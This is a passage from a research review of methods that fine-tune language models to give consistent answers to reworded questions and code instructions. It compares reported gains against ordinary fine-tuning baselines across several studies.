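### Fine-tuning for consistent answers

Several recent methods train language models to give the same answer however someone words a question. In *RoParQ* (2025), the training instructions require the model to restate the question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) trains smaller models on GPT-4's consistent answers to paraphrased questions. It validates them on new questions from the same datasets, but not on new styles of rewording.

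Yu and colleagues did test rewordings from other sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on their generator's rewordings of SimpleQuestions. They then had four language models, including their own generator, each reword every test question eight times, and discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. A question counted as correct only if the model answered every remaining version correctly:

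| Source of test rewordings | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Their own generator | 6.1% → 16.9% | 3.8% → 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 6.3% → 18.7% | 7.9% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 9.2% → 12.9% |

On SimpleQuestions, the gain was 11 points on the generator's own rewordings and 8 to 13 points on those from the other models. There is little sign that the gain was an artifact of the generator's style, which would have produced a larger gain on the generator's own rewordings. On PopQA, which was not in the training data, the gains were 3 to 5 points.

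The model became more consistent rather than more knowledgeable. When DeepSeek-V3 reworded questions from SimpleQuestions, the share the model answered correctly in at least one version fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. Among those questions, the share it answered correctly in every version rose from about 14% to 51%.

But rewordings from a new generator are not necessarily in a new style, since all four sources are language models asked to paraphrase and may use similar constructions. Yu and colleagues trained on rewordings from only one source, so their results fill one row of a cross-attack table. They also compared the trained model only with the original Qwen3-8B, not with a model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rewordings.

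*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports nearly perfect transfer in a different setting, with models fine-tuned to keep a correct medical answer when a prompt pressures them to change it. When GPT-4o reworded those prompts with synonyms or translated them, the models succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, compared with 100% on familiar prompts. However, a model that never changed its answer, even in response to valid objections, would score just as well.

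### A cross-attack table for code

Programming offers a much fuller comparison. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, altered the written instructions for programming problems in three ways. Character changes were typos, swapped letters and changes of case. Word changes added or substituted synonyms or changed word endings, and sentence changes used back-translation or altered the tense. For StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with about a billion parameters, they report results for every combination of training and test changes. The figures show how often the model's program passed all the tests:

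| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered | Characters | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.3% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Unaltered instructions | 21.3% | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Character changes | 17.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Word changes | 17.1% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| Sentence changes | 20.7% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| All three | 20.2% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

When the training and test changes differed, the model did worse than after ordinary fine-tuning in four of six cases and gained less than a point in the other two. Training on any of the changes seems to transfer extremely well only when the comparison is with the original model. Training on character changes raised the score on reworded sentences from 3.4% to 16.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.9%, which is 2.3 points more.

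Training helped little even against the kind of rewording it used. Training on character or sentence changes raised the score on the same kind of change by just over a percentage point, while training on word changes lowered the score on word changes by almost 2 points. The test has only 161 problems, so a point is less than two problems. The clearest improvement was 2.3 points on character changes after training on all three kinds.

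Liu, Foundjem and colleagues conclude that training on altered instructions improves robustness, but they rely mainly on relative degradation, the share of its original score that a model loses when the instructions change. Training on word changes cut this loss on altered words from 13.6% to 3.5%, but the model solved fewer problems with altered words than the ordinarily fine-tuned model did. Its loss was smaller only because its score on unaltered instructions had fallen from 21.3% to 17.1%.

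The pattern is similar when averaged over all six of their models, where success on altered instructions rose from 6.2% to 26.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 26.8% with altered training data. The gains in *Hallucination-R1* therefore need the same comparison, though these results don't prove that ordinary fine-tuning would account for most of them too. The cross-attack results cover only one small model, so they can't show whether transfer between kinds of rewording improves with model size.

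A smaller comparison in *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025) gives slight evidence that combining different kinds of training helps. Its random changes include paraphrases and edited words, while its adversarial ones include rewriting by a language model, added noise and changes of order. On a test that combined both kinds, precision was 0.383 without robustness training, 0.384 after training on random changes, 0.386 after training on adversarial ones and 0.397 after training on both. These differences are small, and confirming them would take repeated runs.

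### Numerical changes inside large models

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, did compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning. They adapted the idea behind FreeLB to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but shifted the numbers inside the network rather than training on paraphrases. Where FreeLB limits the size of the shift, Fu and Barez limit the change in the loss and search for the largest shift δ:

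maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

where J(δ) is the loss with the shift, J(0) is the loss without it, and ε is the permitted change. They then train the model to give the desired response with the shift in place. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the meaning, on the assumption that a faithful paraphrase should not make the right response much less likely.

An experiment with 100 requests, each reworded ten times, motivated the choice of large shifts. The rewording that produced the worst response tended to lie further from the original inside the model. The rank correlation between that distance and the loss of quality was modest, at 0.36.

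The tests used paraphrases that people had checked, so they measured how well training on numerical changes carried over to changes of wording. For each request, Fu and Barez took the response to the least successful paraphrase and estimated how likely a judge was to prefer it to a reference answer from GPT-4. Their training raised this figure by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The limit on the loss may partly explain the small gain, because a shift that barely changes the loss gives the model few errors to correct.
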